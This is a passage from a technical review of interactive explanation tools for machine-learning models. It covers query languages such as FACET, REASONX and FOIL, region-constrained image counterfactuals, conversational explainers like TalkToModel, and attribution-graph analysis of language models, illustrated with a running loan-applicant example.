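| Stored bitvector | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings range starts below 7.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Income range starts below 2.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row has a 1 wherever both rows above it do. FACET now loads only C, D and E and tests them against the exact conditions. A typical processor combines 64 digits at once, so combining two strings that cover 64,000 regions takes about 1,000 steps.

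The splits divide the feature space into a grid. If a query sets no helpful limits, the search starts in the grid cell that contains the applicant and spreads to neighbouring cells until it finds a suitable region. Locked features and what-if limits let it go directly to the relevant cells. This speed depends on work done before the user arrives, which the lender would have to redo whenever it changed the model.

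### From screen controls to a query

Few loan applicants will write SQL, so VanNostrand and colleagues built a dashboard that writes the query for them and sends a new one after every adjustment. Each feature has a card with a slider at either end of its permitted range, and moving a slider changes the what-if limits. Clicking a lock adds the feature to the list of those left unaltered. Users can also rank the cards by how much each feature matters to them, and FACET turns this order into weights.

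The results appear as bars on number lines, coloured by whether the current application already meets them, with a summary in words underneath. In one example, the co-applicant's income is zero and would need to be between $1,752 and $2,322. Users can save the controls and explanation together as a scenario, then change the settings and switch between the two versions.

The interface does not let users express everything the language can. VanNostrand and colleagues describe no control for the minimum width of a range, although setting it is the main way to ask for a plan that tolerates mistakes. Ordering the cards also conveys less than setting weights. Our applicant can put the loan above savings but cannot specify that it matters twice as much, so the designers have to choose how far apart the weights are, as they do in the ranking method of Budde and colleagues.

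VanNostrand and colleagues prepared the dashboard as a demonstration for a database conference and do not report testing it with users. In their earlier comparison of ranges and points, nobody wrote a query or adjusted a control.

### Conditions that relate features, cases and models

Every filter condition in FACET's example query concerns a single feature. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) describes a language that would let our applicant state her condition about the price of the car. REASONX represents everything as linear constraints, which compare a weighted sum of features with a number. A path through a decision tree becomes a list of these constraints, one for each split. The applicant's current values, her limits and any background knowledge are also written as linear constraints.

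Seven operators combine these lists:

| Operator | Result |
|---|---|
| `inst` | The paths on which a tree gives a chosen decision with at least a chosen confidence |
| `{U}` | The user's own constraints |
| `cross` | Every way of combining one list from each input |
| `sat` | Only the combinations that some case could satisfy |
| `π` (projection) | What the constraints imply for selected features |
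| `inf` | The constraints plus the smallest possible value of a chosen distance |
| `relax` | The same constraints, with limits such as "less than 8" replaced by "at most a tiny amount below 8" |

Each operator returns lists of linear constraints, so a user can feed any answer into the next query.

The lender's rule is a tree with one split. Let C stand for the applicant's changed application. The `inst` operator returns the only path to approval:

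4 × C.income + C.savings − C.loan ≥ 10

She adds C.income = 2, C.savings ≤ 7 and C.loan ≥ 4. After `cross` and `sat`, the lender's condition simplifies to C.savings − C.loan ≥ 2. Together with her limits, this describes exactly the triangle of plans that suit her, which a box can fill only in part. Now she adds the price of the car:

C.savings + C.loan ≥ 11

This cuts the triangle in half. The remaining part has corners at savings of 6.5 with a loan of 4.5, savings of 7 with a loan of 4, and savings of 7 with a loan of 5. If she cares only about savings, projection gives her the range from 6.5 to 7.

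She can also ask for the smallest total change. If a change of 1 in savings counts as much as a change of 1 in the loan, the answer is

C.savings = C.loan + 2, with C.loan between 4.5 and 5

All of these plans tie, and the equation shows that she may borrow more if she increases her savings by the same amount. The tool offers two distances, total change and largest single change, both calculated on rescaled features. State and colleagues leave other distances to future work, so FACET gives users more direct control over weights.

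Constraints can also link her changed application, C, to her current one, F. For example, the constraint C.age ≥ F.age prevents her age from decreasing. If each extra thousand of income also adds a thousand to her savings, the side effect that GAM Coach ignores, she can write C.savings − F.savings = C.income − F.income.

### Partly specified people and more than one model

The user can also specify only part of the instance. An adviser might enter an income of 2 and a loan of 6 but leave savings open. The answer then covers every applicant with that income and loan. The lender refuses those with savings below 8 and approves the rest.

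Asking for the smallest change now has no exact answer, because savings can be arbitrarily close to 8. Someone with savings of 7.99 needs 0.01 more, and someone with 7.999 needs 0.001. The `relax` operator solves this by stopping just short of 8. The result is correct but of little use to the adviser, because it describes the person in the group who is closest to 8, while someone with savings of 3 still needs 5 more.

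A query can also name two models. The lender's second rule from earlier, which predicted repayment just as well as the first, approves when 2 × income + 2 × savings − loan is at least 9. The applicant can require approval under both rules, but only if the lender gives her access to both models. Every plan in her smaller triangle qualifies, since the lowest score among them under the second rule is 12.5.

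State and colleagues demonstrate the same idea with two decision trees trained on different halves of the Adult income dataset. For one man predicted to have a low income, the first tree switched to "high income" when his capital gain exceeded 5,095.5, and the second when it exceeded 5,119. A plan to reach 5,100 would have worked with one tree and failed with the other. Both trees switched back to "low income" above 5,316.5 and returned to "high income" only at around 7,060. A user who saw only the nearest counterfactual would not know about this gap, but REASONX lists the two high-income ranges separately.

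The answers can be incomplete when a query minimises distance, because the solver finds one best combination of values for categories and whole-number features and does not look for ties. It could miss an equally close plan with a different type of employment.

### When the model is not a decision tree

REASONX explains decision trees. To explain a neural network or a large ensemble, a developer first trains a tree to imitate it, either everywhere or only near the case in question. The explanations describe this surrogate tree, so their value depends on its fidelity, meaning how often it agrees with the original model.

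Fidelity varied widely across five datasets, four of them about credit. Surrogates limited to three levels of splits agreed with the original model on 98.3% of cases for Give Me Some Credit but only 76.7% for South German Credit. Local surrogates usually did better. On South German Credit they had a fidelity of 95.2%, but REASONX produced output for only 65% of cases. State and colleagues attribute the missing output to neighbourhoods too narrow to reach the decision boundary, which leave the tree with no example of the other decision.

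REASONX can check an explanation against the original model. If the explanation is a single case, REASONX runs the model on it. If it is a range, REASONX draws 10,000 random cases from it and reports the share that get the desired decision. Sampling works only if every numeric feature has an upper and a lower limit and every category is fixed. It also doesn't account for how features vary together, so an unlikely combination of very low income and very high savings counts as much as a common one.

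Deeper surrogates are more faithful but slower to query. These are averages over 100 cases from the Adult dataset, where the original model was an ensemble of boosted trees and race and sex had to stay unchanged:

| Surrogate depth | Fidelity | Rules per case | Time, total change | Time, largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92.1% | 3.86 | 0.05 s | 0.19 s |
| 4 | 94.0% | 6.51 | 0.10 s | 0.64 s |
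| 5 | 94.8% | 12.48 | 0.26 s | 2.11 s |

Two more levels added less than three percentage points of fidelity, but took five to eleven times as long and gave the user three times as many rules to read. DiCE, an established counterfactual search, took 1.0 to 1.7 seconds on the same task. It found an answer in every case, while REASONX found one in 96% of cases.

REASONX's counterfactuals were also about ten times closer to the original cases than DiCE's. This advantage is hard to interpret because REASONX measures the distance to the surrogate's decision boundary. A point just across that boundary may still be on the wrong side of the boundary of the model being explained.

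Each revised query starts from scratch, whereas FACET reuses its stored regions for every request. This hardly matters when the delay is a quarter of a second. The interface is a greater obstacle for applicants, because users declare cases and constraints in Python code. State and colleagues designed it for developers, and they leave user studies to future work, including how easily people can turn what they know into constraints.

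### Abductive explanations as formulas

The queries so far mostly concern changes that would reverse a decision. Another group of languages, based on formal logic, lets users define what counts as an explanation. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (Arenas, Baez and colleagues, 2021) introduced FOIL, the first of the languages discussed here.

FOIL works with features that are either true (1) or false (0). A partial instance gives each feature the value 1, 0 or ⊥, where ⊥ means "left open". Replacing every ⊥ with 1 or 0 gives a completion. For example, the partial instance (1, ⊥, 0) has the completions (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0).

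In a simplified version of the loan example, a lender asks whether the applicant's income is high, whether her savings are high, and whether the loan is small. It approves people with a high income who also meet at least one of the other two conditions. Our applicant answers no to all three questions, written (0, 0, 0), so the lender refuses her.

Two partial instances explain the refusal. The first, (0, ⊥, ⊥), guarantees it because nobody without a high income gets a loan. The second, (⊥, 0, 0), guarantees it because even a high income is not enough without high savings or a small loan. If any value fixed in either instance were left open, that instance would no longer guarantee refusal, so both are abductive explanations.

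FOIL can define this notion with two basic relations. Pos(x) means that x has no open values and the model's decision on it is positive. x ⊆ y means that y has the same value as x wherever x has one. The definition starts with the guarantee:

Suff(x, y) = Full(x) ∧ y ⊆ x ∧ ∀z [(y ⊆ z ∧ Full(z)) → (Pos(x) ↔ Pos(z))]

In words, x is a complete instance, y contains some of its values, and every completion z of y gets the same decision as x. (Full(x) means that x has no open values, and FOIL can define that as well.) An abductive explanation must also contain nothing superfluous:

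Abductive(x, y) = Suff(x, y) ∧ ∀z [z ⊂ y → ¬Suff(x, z)]

Here z ⊂ y means z keeps only some of the values in y. For our applicant, the formula accepts (0, ⊥, ⊥) but rejects (0, 0, ⊥), because its first value is enough to guarantee refusal.

Users do not have to write such symbols. Arenas and colleagues built a prototype with a more readable syntax, similar to SQL. In their example, a bank's model uses seven yes-or-no features, and the user asks whether the model would accept at least one married person without children. The answer is yes. The prototype can also load decision trees trained with standard software and convert their numeric splits into yes-or-no features.

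### What FOIL cannot express, and why it is slow

Our applicant may want the shortest explanation, which is (0, ⊥, ⊥) because it uses one value and (⊥, 0, 0) uses two. No FOIL formula can select the shortest explanation for all models. *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barcelo and colleagues, 2023) proves that this limit holds even if every model is a decision tree. A FOIL formula can express whether one partial instance contains another, but it cannot compare how many values they have.

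*EXPLAINER* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed proof that no FOIL formula can define the shortest abductive explanations. The proof compares two models. Each has its features divided into two blocks and outputs "yes" when all the features in at least one block are true. For an instance with every feature true, each block is an abductive explanation. In the first model the blocks are the same size, so the second block is one of the shortest explanations, but in the second model that block has one extra feature, so it isn't. A FOIL formula has a fixed number of nested quantifiers ("there is" and "for every"), which limits how finely it can distinguish large blocks. Once the blocks are big enough, any given formula gives the same result for both models, so it is wrong about one of them.

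FOIL's other problem is speed. Checking one partial instance on a decision tree is easy, since it only requires following every branch consistent with that instance and checking whether all the leaves reached give the same classification. But a quantifier ranges over all partial instances, and with 20 binary features there are 3²⁰ of them, or about 3.5 billion.

A SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values meeting a set of conditions, can often handle one such search. SAT problems can take exponential time, but modern solvers handle many large ones quickly. FOIL also permits searches inside searches. A user could ask whether there is a choice of values for some features such that, for every choice of values for a second group, there is a choice for a third group that leads to approval. Each switch between "there is" and "for every" can make the problem harder, and complexity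 theorists sort such problems into the levels of the polynomial hierarchy.

For every level of that hierarchy, Arenas and colleagues found a FOIL formula that is at least as hard to evaluate on decision trees as the problems at that level. Under standard assumptions, some FOIL queries therefore cannot be answered with any reasonable number of calls to a SAT solver. Only some questions about decision trees are easy to answer, even though people generally regard the trees as easy to interpret.

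The 2021 paper defines a fragment of FOIL that can express some useful queries and can always be evaluated quickly on perceptrons, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, much like our original lender. Surprisingly, evaluating the same fragment on decision trees is NP-hard, so no fast method is likely to work in every case.

### Restricting the questions to get answers

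DT-FOIL, the language for decision trees, adds the missing comparison and restricts its quantifiers to the nodes of the tree. A tree with 2,000 nodes therefore gives each quantifier 2,000 candidates instead of an astronomical number of partial instances, and every query has a fast algorithm.

This restriction is too strict, because finding a shortest explanation requires a wider search. Arenas and colleagues therefore defined two extensions. Q-DT-FOIL permits searches over all partial instances but does not allow searches of alternating types to be nested. Opt-DT-FOIL has an operator that returns the best explanation under a user-defined order.

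They implemented part of both. The general algorithm includes a step that is fast in theory but has an impractically large constant factor, so the program covers only some queries, including all the examples in the paper. It takes on the order of seconds on trees with thousands of nodes and hundreds of features.

Their demonstration uses decision trees with 500 leaves that recognise handwritten digits from black-and-white pixels. One query looks for the smallest change that would alter a decision, and for a picture of a 3 the program found that adding one white pixel was enough. Another looks for the largest change that would leave the decision the same, and for a picture of an 8 the program could flip every pixel.

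ExplAIner, published in July 2026, extends this approach beyond trees. It applies to any class of yes-or-no models for which a computer can quickly check whether all completions of a partial instance get a "yes", and whether they all get a "no". Besides decision trees, this includes certain logical circuits and restricted kinds of logical formula. With the new comparison, the definition of a shortest explanation differs from that of an abductive explanation by a single symbol:

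Shortest(x, y) = Suff(x, y) ∧ ∀z [z ≺ y → ¬Suff(x, z)]

Here z ≺ y means that z has fewer values than y, whether or not y contains them. Like Q-DT-FOIL, ExplAIner does not allow alternating searches over all partial instances. The number of SAT calls needed to evaluate a query therefore depends on the query, not the size of the model, although each call may take longer for a larger model.

### From checking an explanation to finding one

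Evaluating a query only checks whether a proposed explanation qualifies, but our applicant has none to propose and wants the system to find one. For some ExplAIner queries, finding an explanation is much harder than checking one, and under standard assumptions no polynomial number of SAT calls is enough. A smaller language, Opt-FOIL, avoids this problem by separating the conditions an explanation must meet from the order that ranks the candidates.

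The method first finds any explanation that meets the conditions and then keeps looking for a better one. For the applicant's refusal, it could go like this:

1. Ask the solver whether some guarantee of refusal includes the value 0 for income. It does, so fix that value and ask the same about savings and then the loan. The result is (0, 0, 0), her whole application.
2. Repeat the search, but require fewer values. This gives (0, 0, ⊥).
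3. Require fewer values again. This gives (0, ⊥, ⊥).
4. Require fewer still. Only (⊥, ⊥, ⊥) is left, which guarantees nothing, so (0, ⊥, ⊥) is a shortest explanation.

Each round takes at most two questions per feature, plus one to check whether a better explanation exists. Arenas and colleagues proved that the number of rounds also stays manageable for any order the language permits. Users can choose an order that ignores a feature such as gender, or ask for one explanation that covers two people.

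They can also ask for an explanation different from the one they have. If *e* is the explanation already found, the extra condition is ¬(e ⊆ x), which excludes any explanation that contains *e*. The next answer is (⊥, 0, 0). From the shortest explanation alone, the applicant might conclude that a better-paid job would solve the problem, but the lender would refuse her again because of her low savings and large loan.

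In a user-defined order, if explanation A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. A program can check this before running the query, though the only proven upper limit on how long this check takes is enormous. Arenas and colleagues expect no difficulty in practice because they think people will write short, simple orders. They provide no implementation of ExplAIner or Opt-FOIL and no running times, so this expectation is untested.

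### The price of a more expressive language

None of these languages combines free choice of conditions, fast answers and broad coverage of models.

| Language | What users can state | Models | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACET | Limits, widths and weights for each feature | Tree ensembles | Ten times faster than competing methods |
| REASONX | Linear relations between features, cases and models | Decision trees; others through a surrogate | 0.05 to 2.1 s for trees of depth 3 to 5 |
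| FOIL | New types of explanation, but no counting | Any model with yes-or-no features | Some queries too hard even on trees |
| DT-FOIL and its extensions | New types of explanation, including the shortest | Decision trees with yes-or-no features | Seconds with thousands of nodes |
| ExplAIner and Opt-FOIL | Much the same, for more kinds of model | Yes-or-no models that allow quick checks | None |

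The speeds are not comparable, since the systems ran different queries on different models. FACET gains speed by deciding in advance which regions to store. REASONX accepts richer conditions, but if the lender uses a neural network, its answers describe an imitation of that network. The logic-based languages give exact guarantees, but these are least available for neural networks and large ensembles, the models people find hardest to understand, because checking that all completions get the same decision is generally a hard search in itself.

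Yes-or-no features are also more restrictive than they may seem. A program can replace savings with questions such as "at least 5?" and "at least 6?", but nobody can answer no to the first and yes to the second. Unless the system excludes such impossible combinations, an abductive explanation has to guarantee the decision for people who cannot exist, and it may include extra values for that reason alone. Cooper and Amgoud's constraints address this same problem.

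If the car buyer's lender uses a random forest, REASONX can express her condition on the car's price but has to approximate the model. FACET can search regions of the real model, but she would have to check the price condition herself. Checking a single condition is easy, and a system could do it automatically by filtering FACET's regions after the search. The filter might leave no regions, though, because the collection was built without considering the car's price.

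Whether people can write these queries is unknown. VanNostrand and colleagues, State and colleagues, and the ExplAIner paper report no tests of people writing them. Arenas and colleagues support FOIL's usability with their prototype's performance on synthetic and real data, which shows that a computer can answer the queries but not that people can write them.

Mistakes in a query may be hard to notice, because the system gives a correct answer to whatever the user wrote. For example, a feature is necessary if it appears in every abductive explanation, so a user can find the necessary features by asking for those with no abductive explanation that omits them. If the user forgets the "no", the query returns the features that are not necessary. For our simplified applicant, who has no necessary features, it would return all three features.

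## Choosing a region in images, text and network internals

The controls and query languages described so far depend on features that are meaningful on their own. Our loan applicant can lock her income because the lender's model has an input called income. A model also receives a 256 by 256 pixel colour photograph as a list of 196,608 numbers, but a user has little reason to lock the green value of a single pixel. To narrow the explanations of a photograph, a user has to point at part of it. Users can also describe what they want in words, and researchers who study language models select parts of a graph of the model's computation.

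### Marking the part of an image that may change

A visual counterfactual explanation is an edited image that a classifier labels differently from the original. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski et al., 2024) gives the example of a photograph that a classifier correctly labels as a jay. An earlier method edited the photograph until the label changed to "bulbul", another bird. But the edit altered the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and the copyright caption. Any of these changes could have caused the new label, so viewers may credit the one they already suspected.

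A loan applicant could find out which changes she needs by undoing them one at a time. Suppose a plan raises her income to 2.5 and her savings to 7 and cuts the loan to 4, for a score of 13. If her income goes back to 2, she scores 11 and still passes, so she didn't need the raise. If her savings go back to 3 instead, she scores 9 and fails, so she did need to save more. An edited photograph can't be checked this way because it has no list of separate changes to undo.

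Sobieski and colleagues therefore impose a hard limit: only pixels inside a marked region may change. If *x\** is the original image and *R* is a mask with 1 inside the region and 0 outside, they look for a realistic image *x* that gets the desired label and satisfies

(1 − R) ⊙ x = (1 − R) ⊙ x\*

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. For the jay, they produced one edit confined to the head and another confined to the body, and each changed the label to "bulbul".

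To repaint the region, they use a generative model trained to fill in missing parts of images:

1. Partly cover the region with noise, leaving traces of the original content.
2. Let the generative model estimate what the finished image would look like.
3. Run the classifier on this estimate and calculate which changes inside the region would make the desired label more likely.
4. Move the region a small step towards a realistic picture with that label, remove some noise, and repeat from step 2 until no noise is left.

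The second step is there because classifiers are trained on clean photographs and give unreliable guidance on noisy ones. Sobieski and colleagues also smooth and rescale the classifier's guidance, because the raw guidance produces visible artefacts. Starting with more noise allows larger changes but preserves less of the original.

There are three ways to choose the region. An algorithm can score each pixel's importance to the current label, add up the scores within small squares and keep the squares with the highest totals. A user can type a word such as "lemon" and let a segmentation model outline the object. The user can also paint the region with a brush. To simulate painted regions on a large scale, the researchers paired images with random freehand shapes. The table shows how often the label changed as intended.

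| Region | Zebra and sorrel horse | Cheetah and cougar | Egyptian and Persian cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important squares, 10% of the image | 94.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Important squares, 30% of the image | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Outline of the animal | 98.9% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Random shape, 10–20% of the image | 87.6% | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| Random shape, 20–30% of the image | 92.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

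The edits also scored much better than those of earlier methods on FID, a standard measure of realism on which lower is better. With 10% of the image editable, the scores were 8.0, 17.2 and 23.0 on the three tasks, while the best earlier scores were 33.1, 46.9 and 46.6. Part of this advantage comes simply from keeping most of each original photograph. Random shapes covering 10–20% of the image scored even better on all three tasks, and Sobieski and colleagues attribute this largely to the method leaving much of the region unchanged.

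The results for random shapes mean that a user who paints a region will usually get an explanation, but they also make each explanation less informative. If shapes placed without regard to the picture's content change the label about nine times out of ten or more, a user who paints a cat's paws and gets a tiger has not learned that the paws matter more than other parts. Sobieski and colleagues could turn the same cat into a tiger by repainting either its paws or its snout. Comparing how much each region had to change would be more informative.

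Some other examples are more revealing. One photograph shows both a volcano and a seashore, and the classifier labels it "volcano". When only the shore could change, the water turned a lighter blue, shapes like stones appeared, and the label switched to "seashore". This gives some idea of what the classifier treats as a seashore. In a picture of two cucumbers, turning one into a zucchini was enough to change the label.

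Sobieski and colleagues argue that a constrained edit lets people reason causally about the classifier. This is true of location, since nothing outside the region changed. But colour, texture and shape may change together within the region, so the viewer still can't tell which of them mattered. Painting a smaller region can separate these changes only if they are in different places. A failed edit is also inconclusive, because the method samples possible pictures and does not check them all. Very large regions are harder to edit too. The generative model trained on masks covering up to 30% of an image, and quality starts to suffer at around 40%.

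Sokol and Flach instead suggest giving the picture features that people can name. Tools like LIME divide an image into segments and measure how much each one affects the label, but the segments follow edges between colours and may cut a dog's ear in two. If users could merge and split segments first, they could ask about "the ears" much as a loan applicant asks about her savings.

### Asking for conditions in conversation

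Sokol and Flach also built Glass-Box, a voice and chat system that explains the decisions of a decision tree trained on German credit data. The user takes the role of one of ten fictional applicants and can correct the details by saying, for instance, that the applicant is 27 and not 45. Several kinds of question then set conditions on the counterfactual. With the lender's rule standing in for the tree, our applicant could ask:

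| Question | Condition | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Why?" | As few changes as possible | Income of 3.25 |
| "Why, despite my income?" | Income must not be among the changes | Savings of 8 |
| "Why, given my loan and despite my income?" | The loan must be among the changes, and income must not | Loan of 1 |
| "What if I saved 6 and borrowed 4?" | The user supplies the whole change | Approved |

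If she repeats a "why" question, Glass-Box gives the next explanation that meets her conditions, moving on to longer combinations until none are left. If she asks whether the decision is fair, Glass-Box looks for a counterfactual that changes a protected feature, such as age or gender, and reports unfair treatment if it finds one.

With the "why" questions, users can choose which features change but not what values they take. The applicant can exclude income, but she can't say that she needs a loan of at least 4, so she may still get the suggestion to borrow 1. She would have to find suitable plans herself by repeatedly asking "what if".

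Sokol and Flach collected informal feedback from six AI experts at a conference and 11 visitors to a research festival. Many were satisfied with the answers and said the personalised explanations contained what they were looking for, unlike the default one. Some found the synthetic speech slow and switched to text. The most common worry was that users could not argue with the system or convince it that their case was more complicated. The feedback is probably biased towards favourable views, since the researchers approached only people who had shown an interest.

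They also noticed that people tended to apply an explanation of one case to similar cases, although the tree might treat those differently. A conversation may encourage this mistake. A follow-up "what if" question can test whether the explanation still applies, but only if the user thinks to ask it.

### Translating free text into queries

Glass-Box recognises a few forms of question. In *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) instead trained a language model to translate free text into a small query language. Queries can select cases, change features, make predictions, rank features by importance and find counterfactuals, among other things.

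Suppose a user asks what would happen to patients over 30 if their body mass index (BMI) rose by 10. TalkToModel uses a language model to translate the question into three operations: select the patients over 30, add 10 to their BMI, and run the diabetes model. It then puts the result into a prepared sentence instead of having the language model write the answer, which prevents made-up figures. In the paper's example, the share of patients predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%.

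TalkToModel trains its translator for a new dataset by filling question templates with the dataset's feature names and values, which yields 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of questions and queries. For testing, the researchers wrote 50 questions per dataset, had crowdworkers rephrase them, and removed poor rewrites. Their best translator, T5 Large, produced exactly the intended query for about two-thirds to three-quarters of the questions.

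| Dataset | Test questions | Exact match, all | Exact match, familiar query structure | Exact match, new query structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 200 | 63.5% | 74.6% | 44.6% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 146 | 66.4% | 76.9% | 24.1% |
| Diabetes | 190 | 76.8% | 84.4% | 51.2% |

Exact match is a strict test and may count some harmless differences as errors. Even so, the low scores in the last column matter, because the main attraction of a query language is being able to combine conditions in unusual ways. Language models have improved a lot since 2022, and a current one would very probably do better.

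The errors that remain may be as hard to spot as mistakes in a hand-written query. TalkToModel restricts the translator to its query language, so even a wrong translation has the correct form. The prepared sentences offer some protection because they repeat the conditions used, such as "age greater than 30", so an attentive reader can notice when one is missing.

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular point-and-click dashboard. Forty-five healthcare workers and 13 people with machine-learning training used each tool to answer five questions about a diabetes model.

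| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: accuracy on those | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Machine-learning group: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Machine-learning group: accuracy on those | 62.5% | 100% |

The healthcare workers answered about 79% of questions correctly with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard, counting unanswered questions as wrong. The median time per question fell from 158.8 seconds with the dashboard to 76.3 with TalkToModel. Among the healthcare workers, 73% said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future, compared with 54% of the machine-learning group. One person in the machine-learning group preferred to look at the data directly.

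This accuracy is higher than one would expect from the translation scores. The study used the diabetes data, where translation worked best, and participants sent over 1,000 messages for 290 questions, so they may often have rephrased their questions. Slack and colleagues report that the system failed to resolve only six messages.

The study is strong evidence that people can look up facts about a model faster by asking than by searching menus. Nearly half of the healthcare workers' errors on the dashboard came from two questions about the most important features for one patient, which took several steps to answer. The study is weaker evidence about choosing an explanation, because the researchers wrote the questions and each had one right answer.

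TalkToModel also gives users less control over counterfactuals than its free-text interface suggests. Its counterfactual search accepts a group of cases, a number of explanations and a desired decision, but no limits on features. If our applicant asked for ways to get approval with a loan of at least 4, the translator might drop her condition or use it to select other applicants with loans that large. A translator that wrote queries for FACET or REASONX would avoid this problem because both can express her condition. Unless the user names a method for ranking features by importance, TalkToModel runs several and picks the one whose top features affect the prediction most when altered.

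### Pruning, pinning and grouping inside a language model

An attribution graph traces how activity inside a language model led to one output. Its nodes include the prompt's words, possible next words and internal features (patterns of activity that often correspond to a concept). For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", researchers found a path from "Dallas" through internal features for Texas to the answer "Austin".

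In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) produce such graphs by training a second network to imitate parts of the model with internal features, only a few of which are active at a time. For a given prompt, they add error nodes to make up the difference between the imitation and the model. They also hold fixed the model's attention, which moves information between positions in the text, so that each feature's effect on later ones is a simple sum.

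Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so somebody has to choose what to look at. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe an open-source tool for this, which people can also use in a browser on the website Neuronpedia. A user works in five steps:

1. **Prune.** Set how much of the total influence on the output to keep, and the software removes the weakest nodes and connections.
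2. **Inspect.** Click on a node to see what feeds into it, what it affects and which texts activate it most, then give it a label.
3. **Pin.** Move the important nodes into a smaller graph.
4. **Group.** Combine nodes that seem to do the same job into a supernode, such as "Texas".
5. **Intervene.** Turn a supernode up or down in the model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

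Pruning relies on indirect influence. Suppose "Austin" gets 60% of its input from the Texas node and 40% from a node for capitals, and Texas gets 90% of its input from "Dallas" and 10% from an error node. The influence of "Dallas" on "Austin" through Texas is then 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If the matrix *A* holds all these shares, with negative effects counted by their size, the sum over paths of every length is

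B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Ameisen and colleagues show how different pruning thresholds affect the graph for a prompt that asks for an acronym. Their completeness score measures how much of the input to important nodes the graph accounts for, treating removed nodes as missing.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
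| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

No threshold is correct in itself. A user who stops at 27 nodes can read the whole graph in one sitting, but the graph leaves out much of what produced the answer.

Pinning removes more. Ameisen and colleagues often leave out parts that the model's answer depends on but that they consider boring, such as internal features that activate when the prompt is a maths problem. They deliberately do not calculate how much of the model's behaviour their final diagrams account for, so a reader can't tell whether the omitted nodes were routine or were another way the model reached the answer. Grouping also hides detail. In one graph, three internal features respond to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts. The researchers merged them because only the initial D mattered for the acronym, but the differences might matter for another prompt.

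The graph may lack the nodes a user needs. When Ameisen and colleagues asked a model to pick the year the Second World War ended from three options, the graph traced the answer "B" to an internal feature for text that follows "(b)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that step depended on attention. The graphs also leave out inactive internal features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. In the graph for a disguised request to write malware, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so nobody could trace why the model refused. For one small model, Neuronpedia has since added graphs with attention nodes, built by a group called OpenMOSS.

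### Would another analyst choose the same nodes?

Selecting nodes takes judgement, and annotating one graph fully can take one to two hours. No one appears to have tested whether two people given the same graph would pin the same nodes and reach the same explanation. There is reason to doubt they would, since Ameisen and colleagues group nodes by different criteria depending on the claim they want to illustrate, and leave readers to judge whether the groups make sense. They also made many labelling mistakes in arithmetic, where they could check the labels against every possible sum. For example, they labelled an internal feature as responding to any sum ending in 5, when it responds only to adding numbers that end in 6 and 9.

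The closest evidence comes from attempts to automate the work. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model describe each internal feature and sort the descriptions into groups. They compared the result with human annotations of 15 graphs, using a language model as the judge in two tests. The judge had to pick the one description out of ten that belonged to a group, and the five texts out of ten that activated the group.

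| Grouping | Internal features grouped | Groups | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 33.7 | 6.6 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Language model, top 100 internal features | 48.5 | 7.1 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Language model, whole pruned graph | 207.5 | 8.3 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | – | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The first test favours the language model, which formed its groups from the same kind of descriptions. The model did about as well as people on the second test. But these scores only measure whether a group is coherent, and a coherent group may not contain the right nodes. Groupings that cover 34 and 208 internal features score nearly the same on the second test, so a good score isn't enough to decide which account to believe.

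The method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to show the known structure.

Other tools group or select nodes by different rules. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) clusters them by which words activate them and which outputs they promote, though the user still sets the number of clusters. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) groups them by how they respond to a set of related prompts, and *Circuit-Diff* (2026) selects nodes whose role in the graph changes under a factual edit. An automatic rule gives analysts who use it a more consistent starting point, but someone must still choose the rule.

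### What a system can check

A program can easily check an edited image by running the classifier to confirm that the label changed and comparing the image with the original to confirm that every pixel outside the region stayed the same. However, it cannot check whether the edit means anything to a person.

When a user makes a request in words, a program can check that an answer satisfies the resulting query, but not that the query matches what the user meant. If our applicant asks for plans that leave her income unchanged, the program can verify that a plan does so and leads to approval. But if the translator left out her minimum loan amount, a plan for a smaller loan will still pass. Showing her the query's conditions before the search would let her catch the error.

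Attribution graphs have no comparable pass-or-fail test. A painted region or a spoken condition narrows a set of complete explanations, and a program can test each one separately. Pinned nodes are part of one large explanation, and researchers can test only particular predictions drawn from it. Hanna and colleagues did this for the Dallas prompt by reversing and amplifying the model's internal features for Texas and strengthening those for California. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44.1% to 8.7%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30.3%.

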